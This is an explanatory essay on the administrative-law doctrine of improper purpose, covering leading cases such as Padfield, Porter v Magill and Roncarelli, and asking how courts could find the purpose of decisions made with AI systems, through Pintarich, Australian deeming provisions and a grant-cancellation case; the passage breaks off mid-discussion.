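# Could an AI system's decision be invalid because of an improper purpose?

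## What is an improper purpose, and what does it do to a decision?

In administrative law, a public body acts for an improper purpose when it uses a power for a purpose other than those for which the legislature granted it. For example, a council with the power to close roads for repair acts for an improper purpose if it closes one to ruin a shopkeeper's business. Courts in England, Canada, Australia and other common-law countries can set such a decision aside, and similar limits bind company directors and trustees. Judges developed the rule for ministers, councillors and officials, whose letters and minutes often show what they were trying to do. Public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or help make some of their decisions, and it is much less obvious where a judge should look for the purpose of those decisions.

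The usual route to court is judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Persuading the judge that the decision was foolish is not enough to win. Purpose matters to lawfulness because a legislature gives a power for some purpose, and a body that uses it for a different one is doing something the legislature never authorised. Often the statute contains no express limit, only words such as "may, at its discretion", and judges work out the limit from the rest of the Act.

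### Four leading cases

The modern English rule comes from *Padfield v. Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968), a dispute over milk prices decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. Dairy farmers in England and Wales had to sell to a central board, which paid a different price in each of eleven regions. Farmers in the South East had the lowest transport costs and wanted a higher price, but they could not get a majority on the board because most of its members represented regions that would have lost by the change. The Agricultural Marketing Act 1958 allowed the Minister of Agriculture to refer complaints to an independent committee of investigation, but he refused to refer theirs. His department wrote that the complaint raised wide issues and that the board's own democratic machinery should deal with it. An earlier letter had said that if the committee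 upheld the complaint, people would expect the Minister to act on it.

Lord Reid rejected the argument that the Minister's discretion was "unfettered". Parliament must have given ministers the discretion to promote "the policy and objects of the Act", which a court determines, as a question of law, by reading the Act as a whole. Parliament had set up the committee for grievances that a majority on the board might never remedy, so refusing a referral because the board should resolve the matter defeated the committee's purpose. Lord Upjohn accepted that the Minister had considered the complaint painstakingly and in good faith, but still held the refusal unlawful. Giving no reasons would not have made it lawful, because if everything points towards one course and a minister takes another without explanation, a court may infer that there was no good reason. The principle is still regularly used,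 and governments sometimes win under it. Dobson's *Threads of Steel* describes a 2011 challenge by the housebuilder Cala Homes to the abolition of regional planning strategies, which the government defeated on a fine reading of the Padfield principles.

In *Congreve v Secretary of State for the Home Office*, decided in December 1975, the Court of Appeal held that the Home Secretary had abused his power to revoke television licences by using it to raise money that Parliament had given the executive no power to demand. The government had announced that the price of a licence would rise from £12 to £18, and about 24,500 people bought a new one early at the old price, which no statute forbade. The Home Office wrote to demand the £6 difference and threatened to revoke the licence of anyone who did not pay. According to Hansard (1975), the official report of parliamentary debates, one peer wanted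 the people responsible for the unlawful action to pay the claimant's costs, but the government replied that they would be paid from public funds.

The House of Lords' *Magill v. Porter* (2001), usually cited as Porter v Magill, concerned a council's plan to sell homes for electoral advantage. Section 32 of the Housing Act 1985 allowed councils to sell land and homes. At the 1986 elections the Conservative majority on Westminster City Council had dropped from 26 to 4. The council's leader, Dame Shirley Porter, and her deputy, David Weeks, were among those who chose the eight most marginal wards and planned to sell 250 council homes a year there, believing that owner-occupiers were more likely to vote Conservative. After a barrister advised that the council could not lawfully confine the sales to marginal wards, the group raised the target to 500 sales across the city, enough to produce the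 250 it wanted in those wards. The council then designated for sale 74% of the eligible homes in the eight wards and 28% of those elsewhere. When opposition councillors asked why those eight wards mattered, members and officers looked for a rationale other than marginality and did not find one.

Lord Bingham held the policy unlawful because its object was electoral advantage, not a proper housing aim. He quoted a textbook's statement that Parliament confers public powers "as it were upon trust, not absolutely". The case had come through the council's auditor instead of judicial review, so Porter and Weeks were held personally liable for about £20 million, according to Mondaq's *The Westminster District Audit Case Generally Applicable Legal Principles*. An improper purpose alone would not have made them liable. The auditor also had to show wilful misconduct, meaning that they knew they were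 acting wrongly or did not care whether they were.

In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Roncarelli v. Duplessis* (1959), the purpose came from someone other than the official who held the power. Frank Roncarelli ran a Montreal restaurant that had held a liquor licence for about 34 years, first under his father and then under him. He was a Jehovah's Witness, and in some 380 cases he had stood bail for fellow Witnesses arrested for selling religious literature without a pedlar's licence. Quebec's liquor statute allowed the Liquor Commission to cancel any permit at its discretion. In December 1946 the Commission's manager, who was also its only member, cancelled Roncarelli's permit after telephone conversations with Maurice Duplessis, the province's Premier and Attorney-General. Duplessis declared that Roncarelli would never have another permit.

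Justice Rand found that Duplessis had dictated the cancellation to halt the Witnesses' campaign, punish Roncarelli and frighten others. Standing bail has nothing to do with selling wine in a restaurant. Rand wrote that in public regulation of this kind there is "no such thing as absolute and untrammelled discretion". Six of the nine judges found for Roncarelli, who received $33,123.53 in damages, but not all of them relied on improper purpose. Chief Justice Kerwin and Justices Locke and Martland relied on the simpler point that Duplessis had no legal authority to direct the Commission. Justice Cartwright, dissenting, thought the legislature had left the grounds of cancellation to the Commission's unfettered discretion. Rand's opinion is the one that lasted, and *The Legacy of Roncarelli v. Duplessis* credits it with leaving a profound mark on Canadian public law.

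### Neighbouring grounds of challenge

An invented case helps to distinguish improper purpose from three other grounds that overlap with it. Suppose a statute allows a council to refuse to renew a market stall's licence for reasons of safety and order. (Real councils license their markets in detail; the Basildon regulations at issue in *An Application by Daniel Terence Brown for an Order of Certiorari* required a licence-holder to attend the stall on every market day.) A council officer refuses to renew the licence of a fruit seller who has twice complained about the council's rubbish collection.

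If the officer refused in order to punish her, or to deter other traders from complaining, his purpose was improper. If he honestly wanted an orderly market and thought that people who write letters of complaint tend to cause trouble, his purpose was proper, but he was wrong to take her complaint into account. A complaint about rubbish is an irrelevant consideration, a factor the law does not allow him to weigh whatever his purpose.

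Bad faith means dishonesty, or making no genuine attempt to do the task for which the power exists. The officer acts in bad faith if he invents a failed gas inspection, or if he refuses without opening the file because he wants to go home. Lord Bingham, quoted by Mondaq, called the Westminster policy "a deliberate, blatant and dishonest misuse of public power". The Minister in the milk case did nothing close to that. Irrationality concerns how bad the decision itself is. Since a 1947 case about Sunday cinemas in Wednesbury, English courts have held that they may strike down a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. An officer with the best intentions can make such a decision, for instance by closing the safest stall in the market over one stray crate.

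All four can be true of a single refusal, as when an officer who wants revenge counts the complaints against the fruit seller, forges an inspection to cover himself, and so closes the best-kept stall in the market. Lord Upjohn said in the House of Lords in *Padfield* that the various kinds of unlawfulness "merge into one another" in practice, and claimants' lawyers tend to plead several at once. But a claimant has to prove something different for each. For an irrelevant consideration, she only has to show that the complaints counted. For an improper purpose, she must go further and show what the refusal was for, and for bad faith she must prove that somebody was dishonest. That difference will matter a good deal when a computer has weighed the factors, because it may be fairly easy to show that a factor moved a score and very hard to show that anybody, or anything, had a purpose in using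 it.

### Mixed purposes

Officials usually have more than one reason for what they do. Counsel for Porter and Weeks relied on this, arguing that elected politicians cannot forget about elections and that their conduct was lawful so long as some of their reasons were not purely partisan. Two judges in the Court of Appeal had been sympathetic, including Lord Justice Kennedy, who wrote that councillors need "sound local government reasons, not just excuses". The House of Lords accepted part of the argument. Councillors who use a housing power for housing purposes may hope that voters will thank them for it, but they may not use the power in order to win votes.

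The distinction between an aim and a welcome side effect does not settle whether a decision is valid when a body has two aims and only one is lawful. Courts have used at least three tests in such cases.

Courts look for the dominant purpose of a decision. In Westminster Corporation v London and North Western Railway (1905), a council had power to build public lavatories but not a pedestrian subway. It built lavatories under a street with an entrance on each side, so pedestrians could also use the passage to cross. The House of Lords let the works stand because the lavatories were the real object and the crossing was incidental.

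Under a stricter English test, a decision is invalid if an improper purpose materially influenced it. In R v Inner London Education Authority, ex parte Westminster City Council, reported in 1986, the authority had hired an advertising agency for a campaign about government limits on spending. It had a statutory power to publish information about local government. Mr Justice Glidewell found that it wanted to inform the public, which was lawful, and also to win the public over to its view, which was not. He concluded that the unlawful purpose had materially influenced the decision, which was therefore invalid even though informing the public was also a real aim.

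Under the but-for test, Australian courts ask whether the decision would have been different without the improper purpose. The test comes from the High Court of Australia's *Thompson and Others v. The Council of the Municipality of Randwick* (1950). A Sydney council proposed to build a new road and compulsorily purchase far more land than the road needed. Its engineer calculated that the road would cost £8,220, against £7,950 for finishing the existing streets. Reselling the surplus land at a profit of £2,046 would cut the road's cost to £6,174, making it the cheaper scheme. The judges held that the statute did not authorise the scheme, and added that even if it did, the council was abusing its power. Profit did not have to be the only purpose, as long as it was a substantial one, in the sense that the council would not have tried to take the surplus land without it.

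Almost all the evidence for that finding came from the design of the scheme. The council proposed to take a narrow strip from three plots for a footpath, which freed part of a closed street for building lots, and it left out land that looked unlikely to resell at a profit. It had never offered the owners the chance to rearrange their plots themselves. The judges also said that the council was "not acting in good faith", but explained that they meant it was using its powers for an ulterior purpose, not that it was dishonest. Justice Rand used "good faith" in much the same broad way. This usage is common in older cases, but it blurs the distinction between dishonesty and improper purpose, which is worth keeping because many people pursue an improper purpose sincerely.

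Under the but-for test, a decision can also be valid despite an additional improper purpose if the authority would have made the same decision without it. Student Law Notes' *Samrein Pty Ltd v Metropolitan Water, Sewerage & Drainage Board* describes a 1982 dispute over whether an authority acted for an improper purpose when it compulsorily acquired land, which it meant to use partly for a commercial joint venture. The High Court distinguished the Randwick case and the acquisition stood.

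The result can depend on which test is used. Suppose the fruit seller's stall also blocked a fire lane. The officer cared mostly about the fire lane, but would have let her off with a warning if she had never complained. His refusal passes the dominant-purpose test but fails the but-for test, because he would not have refused without the wish to punish her. Now suppose he would have refused over the fire lane anyway, but the wish to punish her was also a real part of his thinking. The refusal passes the but-for test but may well fail the material-influence test. Broadly, Australia has settled on but-for, while English judges have used both of the other tests without finally choosing between them. The Westminster auditor's findings met both English tests, because he found that electoral advantage had influenced the sales policy and that it was the predominant consideration. The choice of test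 did not really arise in Roncarelli's case because, as Justice Rand noted, Duplessis openly avowed his reasons.

### What "invalid" means

An invalid decision has no legal effect. In judicial review, the court sets the decision aside and, as a rule, the public body, rather than the judge, makes it again. So a claimant who wins gets a new decision, made lawfully, which may have the same outcome.

This is what happened to the milk producers. The Lords required the Minister to consider their complaint according to law, and eight days after the ruling he told Parliament that he was sending it to the committee of investigation (Hansard, 1968). After the committee reported, a new Minister, Cledwyn Hughes, announced in March 1969 that he would not direct the board to carry out its conclusions, so the producers did not get the price they had sought. He said that many farmers, particularly in the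 West, would lose significant income, and that the principle behind the complaint, if pushed to its conclusion, would end organised milk marketing (Hansard, 1969). Lord Reid had made clear that once the committee had reported, the Minister could disagree with it and answer to Parliament for that.

Sometimes there is nothing to decide again. After the television licence ruling, people kept the licences they had bought. The Randwick landowners sued before the council had taken anything, so the High Court of Australia granted an injunction, an order forbidding the council to go ahead. Roncarelli wanted compensation for a business he had closed about six months after losing the licence, and Justice Rand expressly left open whether the cancellation had been void. Acting for an improper purpose can therefore make an official or a public body liable to pay money, as well as invalidating a decision,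 but that liability usually depends on something more, such as the wilful misconduct in Westminster or Duplessis's interference in a commission he had no right to direct.

### Where an AI system comes in

Public bodies use the term "AI" for several different kinds of system. The oldest is a program of fixed rules. A person chooses and writes a rule, such as "refuse if the stall has failed two gas inspections in twelve months", and the computer applies it to every file. Anyone who obtains the rule can read it.

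A statistical score is produced differently. The developer collects past records, such as ten years of licence renewals, and a computer adjusts a set of numerical weights until a formula predicts some outcome in those records as well as it can. The outcome might be accidents at the stall, or it might be what officers decided at the time, which is a different thing to predict. The formula then turns each new applicant's details into a number. People choose the data and the outcome to predict, but typically nobody picks the individual weights, and in a large model nobody can tell much by reading them.

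A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. A council could give one the inspection reports, the correspondence and a page of instructions in ordinary English, and get back a recommendation with reasons. How the model responds to those instructions depends on its earlier training, which the council will usually have had no part in.

Any of these systems can advise an official or make the decision itself. An officer might read the system's output alongside the file and make up her own mind, or the system might issue a refusal that no official sees. Much of practice probably falls between the two, where an officer is formally responsible for the decisions but has only one afternoon to approve two hundred recommendations.

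There are normally also two organisations involved. The deployer is the public body or company that uses the system to make or prepare its decisions, and the developer is whoever built or trained it. They can be the same body, and sometimes the developer is a chain of firms, one of which trained a general model while another adapted it for councils. Parliament gives the legal power only to the deployer, but the developer makes many of the choices that shape the decision and may never have read the statute. In the Quebec case, too, one man held the power and another supplied the purpose, but a judge could hear evidence from both.

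### The market-stall example

Suppose the fruit seller's council buys an AI system from a private developer to replace all or part of its officer's judgement. The statute still allows the council to refuse to renew a licence for reasons of safety and order. The system scores the suitability of every stallholder whose licence is about to expire, and a low score leads to refusal, either automatically or because an officer follows the recommendation.

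The system gives low scores to stallholders who have complained about the council. If two traders have the same inspection and fee payment records, the one who wrote in about the rubbish will score worse. The fruit seller is among those who lose their licences. Her refusal letter mentions safety and order but not her complaints.

If an officer had marked her down by hand for complaining, a judge could use his emails, his notes and his evidence under cross-examination to work out why he did it. Here there is a pattern in the scores, which someone at the council may have asked for or someone at the developer may have put there. It may also have come from the old records without anyone intending it. At this stage nobody outside the two organisations can tell which of these happened, and quite possibly nobody inside them can either.

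## Does the law require a human mind behind a decision and its purpose?

Suppose the fruit seller asks a court to set aside the refusal, and the council replies that there is nothing to set aside, because nobody at the council decided anything. The Australian Taxation Office won a case in 2018 with an argument much like this, though it sounds perverse.

### The unread letter

The case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), decided by the Federal Court of Australia. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late, and in November 2014 the tax office sent him a statement of account for $1,156,787.72. About $821,000 was tax and about $335,000 was the general interest charge, which builds up on unpaid tax. The Commissioner of Taxation may cancel this charge in some circumstances, such as when the delay was not the taxpayer's fault. Pintarich's accountant asked the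 office to cancel the whole charge, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

The two men spoke by phone in early December. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for something in writing to take to his bank. Celantano's note of the call recorded a narrower arrangement, in which Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. To confirm that arrangement, Celantano keyed some details into one of the office's hundreds of letter templates. The computer produced a letter, which went out from another location without Celantano reading it.

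In the letter, which bore a Deputy Commissioner's name, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. That was about $17,000 more than the tax alone and roughly $318,000 less than the total on the statement of account. The next sentence described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest up to the payment date, and Celantano could never explain how that sentence got into the letter. Relying on the letter, the bank lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on the last day. The office then told him it was still considering the interest. In May 2015 it refused to cancel most of it and asked for $344,604.90. A year later, after further applications, it granted a partial reduction.

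Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest, in the December letter, and could not replace that decision with a less generous one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the office was accepting the lump sum in full discharge of both tax and interest. But they ruled against him because a decision to cancel interest requires "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it, and nobody at the office had reached a conclusion. Celantano had not yet weighed the request, partly because he wrongly believed he could not cancel more than $75,000 without a senior officer's approval, and nobody else had considered it.

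The two judges in the majority took their test from *Semunigus*, a 1999 refugee case in which a tribunal member had signed his decision shortly before new submissions arrived. The dispute was about whether he had done enough outwardly to make the decision final. Nobody doubted that he had made up his mind, so the passage about a mental process was not really about the point at issue. The majority accepted that the passage was a general statement which might not fit every question. They also had to distinguish a Western Australian case in which two organisations had applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach in Broome on the same day. The court in that case held that by giving one organisation a permit, the shire had refused the other, whether or not anyone had considered the refusal.

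Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that a decision usually involves a human being reaching a conclusion, but thought this might be fast becoming "an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would regard the outward act as a decision. On that approach, Celantano had clearly made a decision, because he had authority, was dealing with the file his employer had given him, and caused a letter to go out. If he had dictated a letter and signed the typist's mistaken version without checking it, he would still have made a decision. Kerr added that a court's order is a decision even when it does not express what the judge intended.

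The majority conceded that the result might look unfair, but called the circumstances "quite unusual" and unlikely to recur very often. Kerr doubted that. The legal scholar Huggins (2018) also doubted it in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, citing a count of 29 provisions that already allowed computers at 11 federal agencies to make decisions. In October 2018 the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal.

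### If there was no decision

*Pintarich* was about a letter template, not an AI system, and the majority were not considering a process with no human involvement. But their reasoning has an awkward consequence if the council's system issues refusals by itself and nobody looks at the fruit seller's application. If a decision needs a mental process, and a court requires that process to be human, the council has made no decision on her application. Improper purpose is a defect in how somebody used a power, so a judge who finds that nobody used the power does not reach the question of purpose, and the council need not explain why complainants score badly.

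If the council has not decided her application, it is still pending, and she can ask a court to order the council to deal with it. English courts can also review a public body's actions and failures to act, so it matters less there whether something counts as a "decision". Her position would be worse in Australia, because the main federal statute on judicial review is built around that word. In *Addressing Disconnection*, Huggins warned in 2021 that if review requires human input, courts will be unable to review a growing share of what government does. Ng and O'Sullivan (2019), in *Deliberation and automation*, argued for a more flexible and modern reading of the existing principles. According to Huggins, they also saw a difficulty with seeking review under the Constitution instead, since judges have read that route as covering officers who are natural persons.

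The argument that there was no decision is also suspiciously convenient for an agency. The tax office stood by the part of the letter that set up a payment arrangement but disowned the part about interest, which Kerr found highly artificial. Its lawyers could have argued instead that Celantano had made a decision by mistake and that the decision was invalid, but they chose not to. Under either argument, the letter would have had no legal effect on the interest. But an agency that argues there was no decision doesn't have to say what was wrong with the way it used its power. It only has to show that nobody was thinking about the matter, which will often be true with an AI system.

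One way around the problem is to look for the mental process before the computer is used. If councillors vote that a stall with two failed inspections must lose its licence, they have reached a conclusion about every such stall in advance, and a computer that applies the rule carries out that conclusion. This argument works fairly well for a program of fixed rules, but it is less convincing for a statistical score, because the councillors have concluded only that they will accept whatever score the system produces.

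### Statutes that supply a decision-maker

Legislatures can avoid the problem by deeming, which means telling courts to treat one thing as another. Under section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958, the immigration minister may arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions that the minister could make, and the law then treats the minister as having made them. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. They vary a good deal, and some contain no safeguards. The OPC, which drafts Australia's federal bills, sets out current practice in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). That practice requires express authority for a system that itself makes decisions under legislation, and requires the law to nominate someone, by position or title, as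 ultimately responsible.

Deeming answers the argument that there was no decision, since nobody has to prove that the minister thought about a particular visa. It does much less to settle the decision's purpose. Suppose the market statute had a similar section that treated the program's decisions as those of the council's chief executive, who has never heard of the fruit seller. If a court asks what the chief executive actually wanted to achieve by refusing her, the answer is nothing. If it instead treats what the program was doing as the chief executive's own conduct, then the chief executive has penalised a trader for complaining. A court could take either approach if the section only identifies who made the decision.

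Australia's newest provision for automated decisions goes further than most. It is part of a bill to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that the bill passed in August 2026. According to the Australian Government's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), section 59B lets the scheme's chief executive use computer programs for "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. The law treats whatever the program does as the chief executive's act "for all purposes".

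The drafters use "a state of mind" in a narrow sense, to mean being satisfied that a requirement is met. Before a program can do this, the chief executive must make a written procedure in the form of a decision tree. The outcome is always yes if any one of certain circumstances is present and always no if any one of certain others is present. Any other case goes to a human. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a program to establish. In the memorandum's example, the program approves a claim for equipment that costs less than a set amount, is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

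The chief executive must also be satisfied that the tree reflects how he or she would decide, and must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what the chief executive could validly do. So a person does the evaluative thinking when writing the tree, and a judge looking for an improper purpose could start with that document and the papers behind it. If one branch sent everyone who had complained about the agency to "no", the judge could read that branch. A score with thousands of learned weights would be hard to fit into this scheme, so the scheme is of limited help with the systems whose purpose is hardest to find.

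Critics still thought the power too wide. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) told a Senate committee in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* that, to their knowledge, express authority to automate discretionary decisions was unprecedented in Australian law. They wanted a general bar on automating discretion, evaluative judgements and states of mind, except where the result clearly benefits the person affected. They also objected to leaving the main safeguard in a procedure that Parliament cannot disallow. The last round of Senate amendments, listed in the Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), did not deal with automation.

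A general Australian law on automated decisions has been slower to arrive. The royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that raised welfare debts automatically from averaged income figures, recommended one in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarised a public consultation on the idea. Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reported that the government said in July 2026 that the Attorney-General would lead the work. The *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), which independent MP Kate Chaney introduced that September, would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, with a power to override the system. Such a rule would at least put a person's reasons back into the process, assuming that the person really exercises the power.

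### Delegation to a machine

Britain has deeming provisions in a few fields, including social security, but most of its statutes name a minister or an authority as the decision-maker. In general, a person whom Parliament has chosen to make a decision must not delegate it. The main exception is the *Carltona* principle, named after a wartime case, which lets civil servants act in their minister's name because no minister could deal with every file. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers in November 2025, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales said that nobody can assume this exception extends to an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person includes a power to "delegate" to a machine (Sales 2025).

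He told officials to ask first whether they have the legal power to make decisions in this way. Where an active human decision-maker uses AI as an aid, he thought the point might not matter much. Where the human only supervises the system, or is no longer involved, the courts "will have to grapple with" whether the output is a decision in the legal sense. He did not say how they should answer. He also saw a tension between opaque systems and the rule about proper purposes, because it can be hard to find out how or why such a system produced a result.

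If his doubts are right, the absence of a human mind helps the fruit seller, whereas in *Pintarich* it helped the agency. The council had to decide, and it let a machine do so without authority. Her refusal is then unlawful whatever its purpose, so she need not prove one. If the council insisted that nobody had decided, it would come close to admitting her case. Sales suggested that, to be safe, a human with the authority and competence to change the outcome should exercise meaningful oversight after considering all the relevant data. An officer with two hundred recommendations to approve in an afternoon will struggle to show that this happened. If the officer can show it, he has reasons of his own, which a judge can examine in the ordinary way.

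### Is purpose a state of mind?

Even if there is a decision and the council had power to make it in this way, the fruit seller still has to show its purpose, which lawyers understand in two ways. On a subjective account, a purpose is something a person has in mind, and documents and patterns are evidence of it. On an objective account, the purpose is the end that the decision serves when a court looks at its terms, design and circumstances, whatever anyone privately thought. The Randwick road scheme fits either account, since one can read its design as evidence of what the councillors wanted or as showing the purpose of the scheme itself. The two accounts usually give the same result for human decision-makers, so courts have seldom had to choose between them.

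Some judicial language is closer to the objective account. Robert French, a former Chief Justice of Australia whom Huggins quotes, said that a lawful exercise of power must follow the logic of the statute and must not be "directed to a purpose in conflict with the statutory purpose". One could test a scoring formula against this standard without knowing who wrote it. But French was describing a reasoning process and probably assumed that a person was doing the reasoning.

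Bad faith is the doctrine that most clearly requires a person. In *SBBS v Minister for Immigration* (2002), an asylum case, the Full Federal Court of Australia said that an allegation of bad faith is serious because it involves personal fault. Courts will find it only rarely, and mistakes or poor logic do not prove it. The claimant need not show that the decision-maker knew the decision was wrong, because recklessness is enough. On any ordinary view of what scoring systems are, they cannot be personally at fault, but the people involved with them can be. A claimant could plausibly allege bad faith against a manager who learned that the scores punished complainants and kept using them because checking would be a nuisance.

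"Malice in law", by contrast, requires no ill will. Viscount Haldane explained in *Shearer v Shields* (1914) that a person who injures another in breach of the law may not plead an innocent mind, because the law presumes that he knows what it requires. He can therefore be guilty of malice in law without malice in fact. The Supreme Court of India applied the idea in *Venkataraman v Union of India* (1978). The government had compulsorily retired an official of All India Radio under a power to do so in the public interest. She had alleged that a particular man bore her a grudge, but did not press the point, and the government conceded that nothing in her record justified retiring her. The court set the order aside and said that when an authority uses a discretion for an unauthorised purpose, it generally does not matter whether the authority acted in good faith.

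This comes close to what the fruit seller needs. If her stall has a perfect record and the complaint is the only thing against her, a court could say that the council used a safety power without a safety reason, and it would not have to consider anyone's feelings. But the rule then loses some of its content. Retiring someone for no good reason is not obviously the same as retiring her for a bad one, and a doctrine that treats them alike has more or less become a rule about missing justification. It also still requires that somebody meant to do the act, even if they did not mean to do wrong. The council meets that requirement, since it certainly meant to run a system that refuses licences.

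French administrative law has recognised *détournement de pouvoir*, or diversion of power, since the nineteenth century. In the *Pariset* case of 1875, the state had made the match industry a monopoly and wanted to avoid compensating the existing factories. On instructions from the finance ministry, a prefect closed Pariset's factory under his powers over dangerous premises. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, annulled the closure because he had used a safety power to save the treasury money. French lawyers have traditionally called this a subjective ground, because the judge compares the official's aim with the aim of the power. The official's aim is hard to prove, and judges tend to prefer another ground if there is one. The ministry's instructions made it easier to prove in *Pariset*, much as Duplessis's telephone calls did in Quebec.

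European Union law adopted the doctrine under the name "misuse of powers". In *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock, the Court of Justice asked whether objective, relevant and consistent evidence showed that the measure's exclusive or main purpose was something other than the stated one, or was to evade a procedure in the treaty. The evidence had to be objective, but the court was still looking for an aim. That aim was the aim of an institution made up of ministers from twelve countries, and the court did not inquire what each of them had been thinking.

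Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to restrict rights for purposes other than those the Convention allows. In 2013, Georgia detained a former prime minister, Vano Merabishvili, on criminal charges. In *Merabishvili v Georgia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the detention began with a proper aim. It also found that officials secretly took him from his cell one night that December to the chief prosecutor, who pressed him for information about the death of an earlier prime minister and a former president's bank accounts. The court held, by nine votes to eight, that getting this information had by then become the predominant purpose of the detention. It relied on the sequence of events and the surrounding circumstances, and it treated bad faith and ulterior purpose as related but not always the same. On this reasoning, the purpose of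 a legal measure can change while the measure stays the same, which could matter for an AI system that its developer keeps updating.

American equality law is much more demanding. Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute preference for many civil service jobs at a time when more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, did well in the examinations but repeatedly ranked below men with lower scores. The legislature knew that the scheme would shut out women. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that her challenge could succeed only if the legislature had chosen the scheme at least partly "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it.

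Under that test, a council in the market example would not have acted for an improper purpose if it noticed the effect on complainants but kept the system because it predicted accidents well. The test would be hard to apply to the system itself, because it depends on what counted as a reason for someone who was choosing. But *Feeney* is about discrimination under a constitution, and improper purpose in administrative law need not be as narrow. In the television licence case, the Home Secretary's purpose was improper even though he bore the licence-holders no ill will.

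### One purpose from many minds

Courts already attribute purposes to bodies that have no single mind. Judges have found ways to describe what a council was trying to do, even though its dozens of members may vote the same way for different reasons or only out of party loyalty.

One way to identify a council's purpose is to count votes. In *Jones v Swansea City Council* (1990), a tenant claimed damages from the council, her landlord, alleging that it had refused to let her change the use of her premises out of political spite. The courts accepted that she could prove malice against the council by showing that a majority of the councillors present had voted for the resolution in order to harm her, though she failed on the facts. Counting gets harder when motives are mixed, because a minority with a bad motive can supply the votes that carry a motion. In *IW v City of Perth* (1997), a council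 had narrowly refused planning permission for a centre for people with HIV, and only some of those who voted against it had done so because of who would use it. The High Court of Australia decided the appeal on another point.

More often, judges rely on documents instead of counting. If councillors accept an officer's recommendation, English courts will usually infer that they adopted the reasoning in the officer's report. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), about a Chicago suburb that refused to rezone land for mixed-income housing, the US Supreme Court listed other useful evidence, including the decision's effect, the events leading up to it and any departure from normal procedure. With legislatures, courts can ignore mental states almost entirely and take a statute's purpose from its text and structure. In 2011 the High Court of Australia called the idea of a collective mental state behind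 a statute "a fiction which serves no useful purpose".

If a statute can have a purpose that nobody in particular had in mind, perhaps a scoring system can too, and a court could find it in the system's instructions, the choice of training data and the pattern of refusals. The comparison helps the fruit seller in one respect, because it shows that she need not identify a wrongdoer and that a judge can infer a purpose from design and the sequence of events when individual motives cannot be established.

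The analogy supports attributing a purpose to the council from the way it set up and used the system, but it is weak support for treating the pattern in the scores as a purpose by itself. The councillors in Swansea had minds, and the difficulty was how to combine their reasons into one purpose, whereas no single weight in a model has a reason for anything. An officer's report is good evidence because people wrote it to persuade other people, who then acted on it, but a set of weights may contain a pattern that nobody wrote, read or agreed to. Courts also look for the purpose of a statute in order to give effect to it, while they look for an improper purpose in order to condemn what somebody did, and a fiction is easier to accept for the first job.

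The doctrines differ, then, in how much they depend on somebody's state of mind.

| Doctrine | What someone has to show | Does it need a mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a decision, majority in *Pintarich* | A conclusion reached by a mental process, and an outward act | Yes |
| Existence of a decision, Justice Kerr in *Pintarich* | An act within the agency's normal practice that the world would take for a decision | No, although an official had set the process going in that case |
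| Deeming provisions | That the program acted under a valid arrangement | Not for the decision; the wording may leave its purpose open |
| Unauthorised delegation | That the person Parliament chose did not decide | No; a missing human mind is the complaint |
| Bad faith (*SBBS*) | Personal fault, such as dishonesty or recklessness | Yes |
| Malice in law (*Venkataraman*) | An intentional act with no lawful justification | Only an intention to act, which the public body can supply |
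| *Détournement de pouvoir* | That the official's aim differed from the aim of the power | Traditionally yes |
| EU misuse of powers (*Fedesa*) | Objective evidence of a different main purpose | An institution's aim is enough |
| Article 18 (*Merabishvili*) | A predominant ulterior purpose, which a court may infer from events | The authorities' aim is enough |
| US discriminatory purpose (*Feeney*) | A choice made at least partly because of the harm to a group | Yes, though it may be a legislature's |
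| Improper purpose in English and Australian law | A purpose outside those for which the power exists | Unsettled; courts often infer it from design and circumstances |

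## When does the purpose belong to the body that used the AI system?

A court does not have to decide whether an AI system can have a purpose if the officials who used it plainly had one of their own. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, dealt with such a case in May 2026, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Officials had cancelled more than 1,400 government grants, worth over $100 million, in three days in April 2025. They had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel, and the government's lawyers argued that any unlawful sorting was ChatGPT's doing.

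### How officials chose the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency created by Congress in 1965 to support research, archives, museums and teaching. Its chairperson awards grants after outside experts, staff and an advisory council review the applications. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. DEI is a label for efforts to include groups that institutions have historically shut out.

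In the first stage of the review, NEH staff went through every grant since January 2021, when President Biden took office, and rated its connection with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology" as high, medium, low or not applicable. This produced a spreadsheet but no cancellations.

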